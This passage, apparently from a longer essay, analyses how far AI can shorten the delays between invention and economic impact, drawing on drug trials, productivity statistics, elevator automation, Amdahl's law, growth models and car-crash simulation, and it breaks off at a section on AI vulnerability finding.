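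Rentosertib is a clearer case, because AI both picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and generated the molecule. The developers' own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, puts the time from target to preclinical candidate at roughly 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. AI may therefore have saved one and a half to three and a half years. But the company had its candidate by early 2021 and treated the first Phase III patient five and a half years later.

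The Phase II trial split its 71 patients into four groups, and most of the patients kept taking their usual medicines. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that after 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 in the placebo group. The difference of almost 119 millilitres would be a large benefit if it lasted, but with about 18 people in each group, it could easily be chance. If changes over 12 weeks have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the margin of error for the difference is about 130 either way. The best of three doses also tends to look better than it is, because luck partly determines which dose does best.

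The safety results are worrying too. Griffin (2026) reports in a physician's newsletter, *The Arising — November 10, 2026*, that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. Three patients on the highest dose went into hospital when their fibrosis suddenly worsened, while one on placebo had a flare-up that didn't need hospital care. The *TechBio* review calls the safety profile favourable and reports no serious treatment-related events in the highest-dose group. Both accounts can be right if the investigators attributed those three cases to the disease. The numbers are too small to tell whether the disease or the drug was the cause.

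The Phase III trial will enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China. If they are split evenly into two groups, the trial can reliably detect a benefit of about 110 millilitres over a year, under the earlier assumptions. So it is large enough only if rentosertib works nearly as well as it seemed to in Phase II. If each centre recruits one patient every two months, the last patient will finish in late 2028, and approval is very unlikely before 2029. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists another small trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States.

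Promising early results often fade. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped an AI-discovered drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm encouraging brain scans from the first year. Jayatunga and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate is well above the usual 52 per cent, which suggests that AI is good at choosing molecules the body can tolerate. The Phase II sample is too small to show whether these drugs do better than usual at that stage, because in a group of ten ordinary drugs, at least four would succeed about a third of the time. If both rates held and the later stages had average success rates, about 18 per cent of these drugs would reach the market, compared with the usual 8 per cent.

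AI has already had faster success with an old drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. Doctors already knew its safe dose and main side effects, so the drug needed only the later trials.

Protein design shows how much the search has improved. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each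 target. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model.

The gap between the two success rates adds little to the cost of developing a drug. At 10.9 per cent, a laboratory must test 20 designs to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, if the results are independent, and at 19 per cent it must test 11. Testing nine more small proteins costs little compared with any trial in people. The models did better in the second experiment, when they started from proteins that already worked. Of the redesigned proteins, 128 of 182 nanobodies (small antibodies) and 179 of 272 fragments of medical antibodies bound their targets. But a protein that binds its target in a dish may still break down in the blood, provoke an immune reaction or have no effect on the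 disease.

### More candidates for the same patients

If AI makes good drug candidates easier to find, trials will have to compete harder for volunteers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that making ideas easier to produce will only shift the delay to the laboratory and the clinic. Pulmonary fibrosis already has many rival drugs in trials. *Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026) names three, besides admilparant and rentosertib, that companies were testing in June alone.

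If *k* trials for a disease recruit at the same time, each needs *N* patients, and *P* suitable people volunteer each year, filling all the trials takes *kN*/*P* years. With 3,000 volunteers a year, one trial of 1,000 patients fills in four months, but ten such trials take more than three years. *N* is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so if AI quadrupled the number of candidate drugs in trials, they would have to work twice as well to keep recruitment from slowing.

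Tomašev and colleagues also worry that AI will produce treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would make each trial harder to fill. This is true if a narrow drug replaces a broad one that works equally well for everyone it treats. If the new drug is for only a tenth of patients, a trial of the same size takes ten times as long to fill. But many drugs that look weak may work well in a few patients and do nothing for the rest. If a drug helps only one patient in ten, testing it on everyone cuts the average effect to a tenth, so the trial needs a hundred times as many people. Testing only the patients it can help would fill the trial ten times faster, even with a tenth as many patients to recruit from. Better biology could therefore speed up recruitment, provided doctors can identify those patients beforehand.

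Companies could also test their drugs in a joint trial with a single placebo group. Ten separate trials of equal size need twenty groups of patients, ten of them on placebo, while a joint trial needs eleven. The RECOVERY trial tested several drugs this way. But companies would have to agree on a common design and accept a direct comparison with their rivals, which few have wanted to do outside an emergency.

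AI might replace some trials with simulations or analyses of medical records. Tomašev and colleagues think both are useful for discarding bad ideas. But records mostly show correlations between treatments and outcomes, and a drug may look effective because doctors gave it to healthier patients. Simulations need data from people, and most AI systems for drug development were trained mainly on data from cells and animals. Teslo therefore argues that small early trials should come first, since their data could improve later predictions.

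### Changes by regulators

Regulators have recently tried to speed up several of these steps. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, promising a decision in one to two months. The average review takes 1.3 years, so this would save a little over a year out of ten and a half. In February 2026 FDA officials said that one large trial with supporting evidence, rather than two, would become the default for approval. This should save a lot of money and leave more patients for other trials, but it will save less time because companies often run their two trials simultaneously. The agency has also described how it could approve treatments tailored to very rare mutations if a handful of patients clearly improve.

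Changing what trials measure could save more time. For slow diseases, regulators can accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about. The choice of endpoint also affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints in about 92 per cent of approvals, with solid tumours, where it accepts them in about half. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

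AI could help find such signs by comparing data across many old trials, if researchers can get the data. For osteoporosis, researchers already had a good candidate in bone density, which a scan measures in minutes. Qualifying it for use in trials took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered company data, an unclear approval process and a lack of funding for a measure that any competitor could then use.

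## Skills, reorganisation and trust

A firm can buy a machine or program that works well and still lose money on it for years. Staff have to learn the new system, managers have to write new procedures, and someone has to convert old records into a form the software can read. Many firms also keep the old system running in case the new one fails. These costs are called complementary investment, and a firm pays most of them before it gains anything from the technology. Rebuilding a factory around the electric motor was an early and expensive example.

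### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how spending on training and reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. Accountants record a new server as an asset, but they usually treat this spending as a running expense, even if the firm benefits from it for years.

One of their examples is a firm that builds an online ordering system and teaches its customers to use it. Suppose the firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment a year to make 100 units of goods. For two years it puts a tenth of its labour and equipment into the new system. After that, the system lets it produce 5 extra units a year with the same staff and equipment:

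| Year | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Hidden asset | Productivity with the asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| 1–2 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 units built each year | 1.00 |
| 3–8 | 105 | 1.05 | Services worth 5 units a year | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises to 5 per cent above its starting point, so its graph looks roughly like a J. True productivity never changes, because the missing 10 units a year went into an asset and the extra 5 come from using it. If the system lasts six years and the firm needs a 10 per cent return, the investment roughly breaks even.

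For a whole economy, the error in the growth rate is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = *h* × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

where *h* is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of visible investment in the technology, *s* is that visible investment as a share of output, *i* is its growth rate and *k* is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose that firms spend 2 per cent of output on new software, and that each dollar comes with two hidden ones. While this investment grows by 20 per cent a year and the stock by 10, official figures understate growth by 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later drops to 3 per cent while the stock is still growing by 8, they overstate it by 0.2 points. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

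Nobody records *h*, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If investors value firms with a lot of software at far more than their recorded assets, the difference may be the value of the training and reorganisation that came with the software. But investors will also pay extra because a firm has little competition or because they are too optimistic, so this method could easily overstate the hidden investment.

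Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that, with the hidden investment tied to computers and software counted, American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. If these estimates are right, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, and hidden investment was still holding down measured growth decades after firms began buying computers.

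AI was too small to have much effect on these figures in 2017, but spending on it has grown enormously since. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP. If each of those dollars came with 50 cents of unrecorded training and reorganisation, the national accounts would miss output worth about 1 per cent of GDP. The 50 cents is a guess, and may be a poor one, because a few companies buy most of the hardware while their customers do most of the reorganising.

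### Real losses in American factories

In the ordering example, the firm loses only on paper. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, argue that manufacturers who adopted AI had real losses as well. They used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of factories, drawn from a sample covering a tenth of the country's roughly 300,000 manufacturing plants, and Census Bureau data that followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Chatbots were not yet in wide use, so the AI was mostly machine vision, software for predicting breakdowns and similar tools. Their companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021.

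Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, those that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2 per cent, and a third method gave a loss of 44 per cent.

The last figure, 44 per cent, needs some caution. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that AI expertise affects a plant's productivity only by making it more likely to use AI. But the plants that did not report this barrier used only about 8 per cent more AI. If that means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the 44 per cent comes from a productivity gap of about 5 per cent between the two groups, scaled up more than twelvefold. The scaling would also magnify the effect of any other difference between the groups. The assumption passed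 several checks, but the estimate applies only to the roughly 3 per cent of plants for which expertise decided whether they used AI. These plants also tended to have less of their information in digital form, so the two smaller estimates are a better guide to the average factory.

Adopters also changed how they worked, holding more half-finished goods, buying more robots and cutting staff, so the losses were not just an accounting effect. McElheran and colleagues describe one way AI can cause such a loss. An algorithm that learns the best settings for a production line has to try some bad ones first, and the plant loses output while it does.

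Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster than others from 2017 to 2021. Employment grew by 0.8 per cent for each standard deviation of AI use, while it fell by 1.5 per cent across manufacturing. Their sales and output per worker also grew faster. These comparisons include only firms that survived, so they leave out any that AI helped to put out of business. McElheran and colleagues did not know exactly when each firm had adopted AI, so they could not date the turning point. Faster growth over four years suggests that the dip lasts for years rather than decades, but some of these firms may still have been making up lost ground in 2021.

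Younger firms did better than old ones, and so did firms trying to enter new markets. The dip was smaller in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where an algorithm has plenty of similar data to learn from. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, 68 per cent of TFP, compared with 44 per cent overall by the same method.

Older plants lost productivity partly because they gave up management practices that had worked. After adopting AI, they became less likely to review production figures with ordinary workers or make sure that everyone knew the targets. These routines resemble the whiteboards that helped managers learn what workers had noticed in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping the practices reduced old plants' TFP by 32 per cent, and call this roughly half of the 68 per cent loss. But percentage losses compound,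 so a plant that kept its practices would still have lost about 52 per cent. Dropping them therefore explains closer to a third of the loss.

### How widely people use AI in late 2026

According to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites, 25 per cent of American business establishments use AI, and 28 per cent expect to be using it within six months. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 per cent.

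Part of the growth in reported AI use since 2023 comes from a change in the survey question. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Census Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The bureau then asked about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". But use did grow between these two changes, rising in firms with at least 250 employees from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 41 per cent in early October.

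The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use around the start of 2026 at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Some employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in another survey, in November 2025, about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

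Many employees who use AI at work use it only occasionally. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but 32 per cent used it a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65 per cent of employees said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

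The effect on profits is smaller still. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80 per cent said it had made them more productive. But only 37 per cent attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of organisations expanding AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 per cent. About 6 per cent reported a significant effect that amounted to at least 5 per cent of profit.

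### Why wide use has brought little profit

The J-curve is a plausible explanation. If most firms have given their staff AI tools but have only begun to reorganise, they are paying for training and software now and will see the benefit later. The share reporting a profit could also stay flat because new adopters are entering the dip as earlier ones leave it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6 per cent with large gains were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI than to have added it to existing routines. Workers' accounts are also consistent with this explanation. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate.

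This evidence is fairly weak. The most successful firms may have better managers, who would have made money from AI with or without a redesign. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies. Its survey doesn't follow the same firms from year to year, so it can't show whether early adopters pull ahead, as the J-curve predicts.

Several simpler explanations also fit the figures. The total time saved may still be small. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 9 per cent of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for over half of all the hours saved. If this group saves ten hours each on average, that comes to 0.9 hours a week when spread over all workers. Since this is over half of the total, the average saving per worker is less than 1.8 hours, or under 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Some people probably also overestimate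 how much time they save.

Even when AI does save time, the employer may not benefit. A worker who finishes early may take a longer break or spend the time polishing a report, and has little reason to tell a manager who might respond by cutting jobs. If all of a firm's rivals save money too, competition lowers prices and customers benefit instead. AI also costs money to run, and about a fifth of the McKinsey respondents said these costs limited their use of it.

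These explanations lead to different predictions. If the J-curve is the main reason, profits should rise even if AI improves no further. If most of the benefit goes to customers, profits may never rise much, but lower prices or better products should eventually show up in productivity figures. All of these causes are probably at work, and opinion surveys can't measure how much each one matters.

### The elevator without an operator

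The driverless elevators invented by about 1900 could serve a small apartment house but not an office tower. The popular account has the dates roughly right but leaves out this limit. In that account, passengers were too frightened to ride without an operator, and owners got rid of their operators only after a strike in New York in 1945 and a campaign to reassure the public.

The American manufacturer Otis was selling push-button elevators by the mid-1890s, mostly for private houses and small apartment buildings. Pressing a second button did nothing until the first trip was over. This was fine for a few families, but in an office building at nine in the morning, twelve people going to eight floors would have had to take turns pressing buttons while people on other floors waited.

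An operator in a busy building did several jobs, and engineers needed about half a century to automate them all. The dates are approximate:

| Operator's job | What replaced it | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the car still while a door was open | Interlocks on the doors | Early 1900s |
| Stopping level with the floor | Automatic levelling | 1910s–1920s |
| Answering calls in a sensible order | Controls that stored calls and sorted them by floor | 1920s–1930s |
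| Not closing the door on anyone | Pressure-sensitive door edges and light beams | 1930s–1940s |
| Spreading several cars across the building, with a dispatcher in the lobby | Automatic group control | Late 1940s |

In 1924 Otis introduced an elevator system in which the operator pressed buttons and the car stopped at the right floors by itself. The Empire State Building opened in 1931 with elevators of this type. They still had operators, who no longer needed much skill to drive the car but still managed the doors and the passengers.

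On 24 September 1945 about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike. Within days they had kept over a million people from their jobs, partly because members of other unions refused to cross the picket lines. The strike gave landlords a strong reason to want elevators that ran without staff. But New York's building workers had also held a large strike in 1936, and landlords didn't rush to replace the operators then. Landlords were putting up few new offices during the Depression, and had no automatic way to manage a bank of elevators at rush hour.

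In 1950 Otis equipped the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas with elevators that needed no operators, and by the end of the decade most new American office buildings had them. Owners of older buildings took longer because they had to replace working equipment and bargain with the operators' union.

Fear played some part. Manufacturers put telephones and prominent stop buttons in the cars, and some added recorded voices, presumably because not every passenger felt at ease. But people had been riding push-button elevators in apartment houses for half a century, and office workers accepted them within about ten years of the first suitable system. Distrust therefore probably delayed automatic elevators by a few years rather than fifty.

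If engineers had been given a complete design for group control in 1900, it might have saved a few decades. They could have built the controls from relays, the electrical switches that telephone companies already used. They would still have needed to develop reliable automatic doors, and owners had less reason to buy the system while operators' wages were low. The same design would have saved much less time in 1931, because the Depression and the war stopped most office construction for the next fifteen years.

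### What someone could have handed over

McElheran and colleagues also asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Cost was the most common answer, at 43 per cent. Another 28 per cent had trouble finding a use for it, 12 per cent lacked expertise and 9 per cent blamed employees' attitudes. Only about 1 per cent mentioned uncertainty about regulations or standards. Trouble finding a use counts as missing knowledge under the sorting test, and so does much of the lack of expertise. Some of the cost also comes from missing knowledge, since following a known way to reorganise costs less than working one out by trial and error. Going by these answers, missing knowledge mattered more than unwilling staff, though the workers might have answered differently.

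A better training method is also knowledge that people can pass on. If it cuts the time needed to learn a new system from 40 hours to 10, a firm with 1,000 employees saves 30,000 hours. The remaining 10 hours are practice, which employees must do themselves. A manager can likewise copy another firm's procedures in a week but may need months to get people to stop using the old ones.

Consent is different because people may refuse a change they understand. New York's elevator operators knew what push buttons would do to their jobs, and a better design would only have given them more reason to resist. Landlords could offer severance pay or promise to replace only operators who retired, and a good negotiator might have found acceptable terms sooner. But the union still had to agree, and the dispute was over who would get the money the machines saved.

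Much of the useful knowledge in these cases is about people. Managers of the older factories needed to know which meetings to keep after installing AI, and that depended on what workers noticed and whether they would report it. Someone designing a training course has to guess where beginners will get confused. The elevator required less of this kind of knowledge. Engineers could work out how to send cars around a building using only counts of how many people arrived each minute and where they were going. But to decide whether passengers would feel safer with a telephone in the car, they had to know something about how nervous people behave.

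## How the delays combine

Suppose an invention took 40 years to have a measurable effect, and people spent 16 of those years finding missing knowledge. An AI that supplied the knowledge on the first day might shorten the lag by 16 years, by much more, or not at all. The reduction depends on which steps had to wait for others, and on whether the knowledge would have made possible a different way of doing the remaining steps.

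### Steps in sequence and side by side

If nobody can build anything until the research is finished, the total lag is the sum of the separate delays. Research that goes ten times faster takes 1.6 years instead of 16, and the lag falls to 25.6 years. If research goes a hundred times faster, the lag is still slightly over 24 years, because building and training take as long as before. The first tenfold speedup therefore provides nine-tenths of the time that faster research could save.

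When steps run side by side, the longest one sets the total. Suppose that an industry built all its plants in the same year, that they last 30 years, and that engineers need 16 years to design a better kind. The engineers finish 14 years before anyone wants a new plant, so handing them the design on the first day saves nothing. Here the life of the old plants is the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the total duration. (This assumes that the new design isn't good enough to make scrapping a working plant worthwhile under Salter's rule.)

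The result is different if the plants' ages are evenly spread. Owners then replace a thirtieth of the plants each year, so half have the new design 15 years after it arrives. That happens in year 31 if the design takes 16 years to develop, and in year 15 if it is available from the start. Having the design from the start therefore saves all 16 years, even though the research and the plants last as long as before. American factories around 1900 were more like this, since firms were building new ones all the time.

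Savings on parallel steps don't simply add up either. In the earlier example where all the plants date from the same year, shortening their life from 30 years to 10 saves only 14 years, because everyone then waits for the design. Supplying the design alone saves nothing. Doing both saves 20 years. The extra six years require both changes, so a table that gave each cause a fixed share of the lag would have to divide them arbitrarily.

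Reordering the steps can also save time without speeding up any of them. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccine makers built up production during their trials instead of afterwards. This required no new science, but it meant spending money that would be lost if the vaccines failed.

### Repeated cycles

Development usually goes through many build-and-test cycles. Suppose that a new kind of engine needs twelve rounds, each with 6 months of thinking and 12 months of building and testing:

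| Change | Rounds | Thinking per round | Building per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 years |
| Thinking ten times faster | 12 | 0.6 months | 12 months | 12.6 years |
| Instant thinking | 12 | 0 | 12 months | 12 years |
| Half as many rounds | 6 | 6 months | 12 months | 9 years |
| Half as many rounds, thinking ten times faster | 6 | 0.6 months | 12 months | 6.3 years |

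Halving the number of rounds saves more time than making the thinking instant, because each round that engineers avoid saves a year of building as well as the thinking time. Choosing better experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed, can therefore save more time than thinking faster.

A team with an AI that thinks ten times as fast could finish each round's thinking in 18 days, or take the usual six months and do ten times as much. The longer analysis saves time overall if it cuts the number of rounds from twelve to eight or fewer, since eight full rounds take 12 years and twelve quick ones take 12.6.

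In some searches, thinking carefully about what to try next helps little. Nobody could have predicted which mutation would make the penicillin mould more productive, but researchers could still reduce the number of rounds by growing many cultures at once. A chemical company can't build six full-size plants to see which one clogs, so it has more to gain from thinking carefully about the next one.

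### Amdahl's law and its general form

Computer engineers call the limit on steps in sequence Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If that part takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 0.4 and *k* at 10, the speed-up is 1.56, which is 40 years divided by 25.6. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), or 1.67, however large *k* becomes.

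Amdahl's law assumes that more thinking never reduces the amount of building. Economists use a more flexible formula, in which one input can partly replace another. Let thinking have a share *s* of total cost and increase to *x* times its present amount while everything else stays the same. Output then changes by a factor of

((1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, and the formula is Amdahl's law with *x* in place of *k*. If σ is below 1 and *x* grows without limit, the term containing *x* disappears, and output rises at most by a factor of

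(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.7 and *s* at 0.4, the exponent is −7/3 and the limit is 3.3. If "output" means progress per year, a 40-year lag could fall to about 12 years, half of what Amdahl's law allows:

| σ | Greatest gain if *s* is 2% | Greatest gain if *s* is 40% | Shortest possible lag, from 40 years (*s* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.14 times | 35 years |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.24 times | 32 years |
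| 0.5 | 2% | 1.67 times | 24 years |
| 0.7 | 5% | 3.3 times | 12 years |
| 0.9 | 20% | 99 times | 5 months |

As σ approaches zero, the formula describes two steps that run side by side and take equally long, so speeding up only one saves no time. A σ above 0.5 means that thinking can partly replace the other inputs, as when a simulation replaces a test. The answer is extremely sensitive to σ, but existing estimates of it mostly concern machines and workers in ordinary production, not the development of new technology.

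### The weak-links model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole American economy. In its model, output depends on a fixed set of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms automate it once the machine is cheaper. The tasks that machines still do badly are the "weak links" that hold back the rest.

Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 version sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks must be lower because firms can also respond to prices by automating more. They also note that the share of business income going to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1,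 the share would have risen.

Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. If AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which is half of all labour and a third of the economy's inputs by value, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth.

That calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour on those jobs would double and, with the same σ, GDP would rise by about 48 per cent. Binder makes the same point about freed workers moving to the last unautomated task, but he gets much larger gains because he assumes machines do nearly everything else.

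Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to make their forecasts. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and the research improves machines, allowing more automation. They ran the model with two rates of improvement. If machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this second case becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model stops working.

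These results have changed between versions. The draft that Jones and Tonetti circulated in January put the gain by 2060 at 19 per cent. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put it at about 15 per cent and raised growth in the fast case to 13 per cent by 2040. The value of σ seems to have changed too. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones's journal article that summer found that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2, but would give 35 per cent if σ were 0.3.

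The weakest part of the calibration is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each period, and its answers rose from 33 per cent for 1950 to 81 per cent for 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum rate at which machines must have improved relative to people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The conclusion that unlimited software would add little to GDP is safer, because it depends only on σ and software's share.

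Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the past is a poor guide, because AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, since it also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. They chose the share of tasks that machines never learn (3 per cent in one case, none in the others) to show the possibilities, rather than estimating it from data. The dispute is therefore mostly about when robots will be able to rewire an old building or look after a confused patient at night, which economic data can't settle. Bayesian Investor still expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

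Missing knowledge can be a much larger part of what delays a single invention than software is of GDP. AI could therefore save a lot of time on a particular drug or machine even if the most it could add to the whole economy is small.

### Ways around a constraint

The 24-year floor in the first example holds only if the 24 years of building are unavoidable. Engineers might instead design a part that fits into the existing plants. Suppose this is a much harder problem that takes 40 years of research but only 6 years of installation. At ordinary speed the retrofit would take 46 years, so everyone chooses the usual route, which takes 40. If research is ten times faster, the usual route takes 25.6 years. The retrofit then takes 4 years of research and 6 of installation, so the lag falls to 10 years, well below the 24-year floor.

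When knowledge becomes easier to obtain, it makes sense to choose designs that use more of it and less of whatever is slow. In the formula, this appears as a higher σ. Jones and Tonetti allow for something similar by letting people invent new procedures for an old task. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, using whichever procedure was cheapest at each stage.

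Several of the shorter delays in earlier cases came from avoiding a slow step in this way. Pfizer and Ford converted existing factories instead of building new ones, and Iowa farmers could plant hybrid corn in the fields they already had. Baricitinib could skip the early trials because doctors already knew the drug. For a new drug with a larger effect, a smaller trial can be enough.

Knowledge can shorten even biological delays. Breeders who could grow one corn crop a year needed many years to produce pure parent lines. Later breeders planted a second crop each winter in warmer places, which roughly halved that time. They also learned to produce plants with a single set of chromosomes and then double it, which gives a pure line in about two generations instead of six or more. Complete instructions that included these techniques would have saved breeders in 1918 more time than a list of the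 best crosses.

But a replacement that fits the old system may also miss most of the benefit. Mill owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts missed the large gains, which came from rearranging the factory. Some delays also can't be avoided. For example, regulators can't learn what a drug does after a year of use until people have taken it for a year.

### Simulation in car development

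Car makers spent the 1980s and 1990s replacing physical tests with computer simulation, so their projects show how faster analysis affected the build-and-test cycle. Stefan Thomke's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes data on 72 projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999.

In the mid-1980s, Japanese firms took about a year less than Western firms to bring a new car from concept to market, and worked nearly twice as efficiently. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto, who studied 29 of the projects, attributed this to the way the Japanese firms organised the work. They made better use of suppliers, overlapped the stages of development and gave project managers more authority. By the early 1990s, American and European firms had copied many of these practices and narrowed the gap.

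Then three-dimensional design software and better crash simulations arrived. Western firms adopted the most advanced tools faster than Japanese firms, and their crash models divided the car into more pieces, which makes a simulation more faithful. Yet the gap widened again in Japan's favour, which suggests that analysis was not the main thing holding projects back. If it had been, Western firms should have caught up or gone ahead.

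Japanese firms ran their first crash simulations within months of starting to lay out the vehicle, while other firms began months later. The early models were probably crude, but they got designers and test engineers talking while changes were still cheap. Japanese engineers also did more of the computer work themselves. Western firms relied more on specialists, which added a hand-over to every round. In *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, Thomke and Fujimoto (2000) recommend finding and solving problems earlier, which they call front-loading.

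Simulation didn't reduce the number of physical prototypes overall. Some managers paid for more simulations, expecting to save on prototypes. The simulations sped up the thinking, but engineers built extra prototypes to check them. Engineers who had learned from real crashes for decades didn't trust virtual ones. Their distrust was sometimes justified, because the virtual tests were poor substitutes.

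The difference has many other possible explanations. Western car makers were earning record profits in the 1990s and had less reason to hurry, and stricter safety rules may have required more crash tests. Simulation may also have produced savings in projects that started too late in the decade to be in the sample. Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt, in *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, follow German car makers over 35 years and find distinct stages in how they used simulation and what they gained from it. The 1990s data are therefore weak evidence of how much simulation could eventually save, but better evidence that, at least at first, its quality mattered less than when and how engineers used it.

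### Software flaws found faster than they are fixed

Software should be where AI can shorten the delays most easily. A software fix needs no factory or raw materials, and people can copy it almost instantly. AI has also become very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

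In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Part of the work covers open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The company's public count on 2 November was:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
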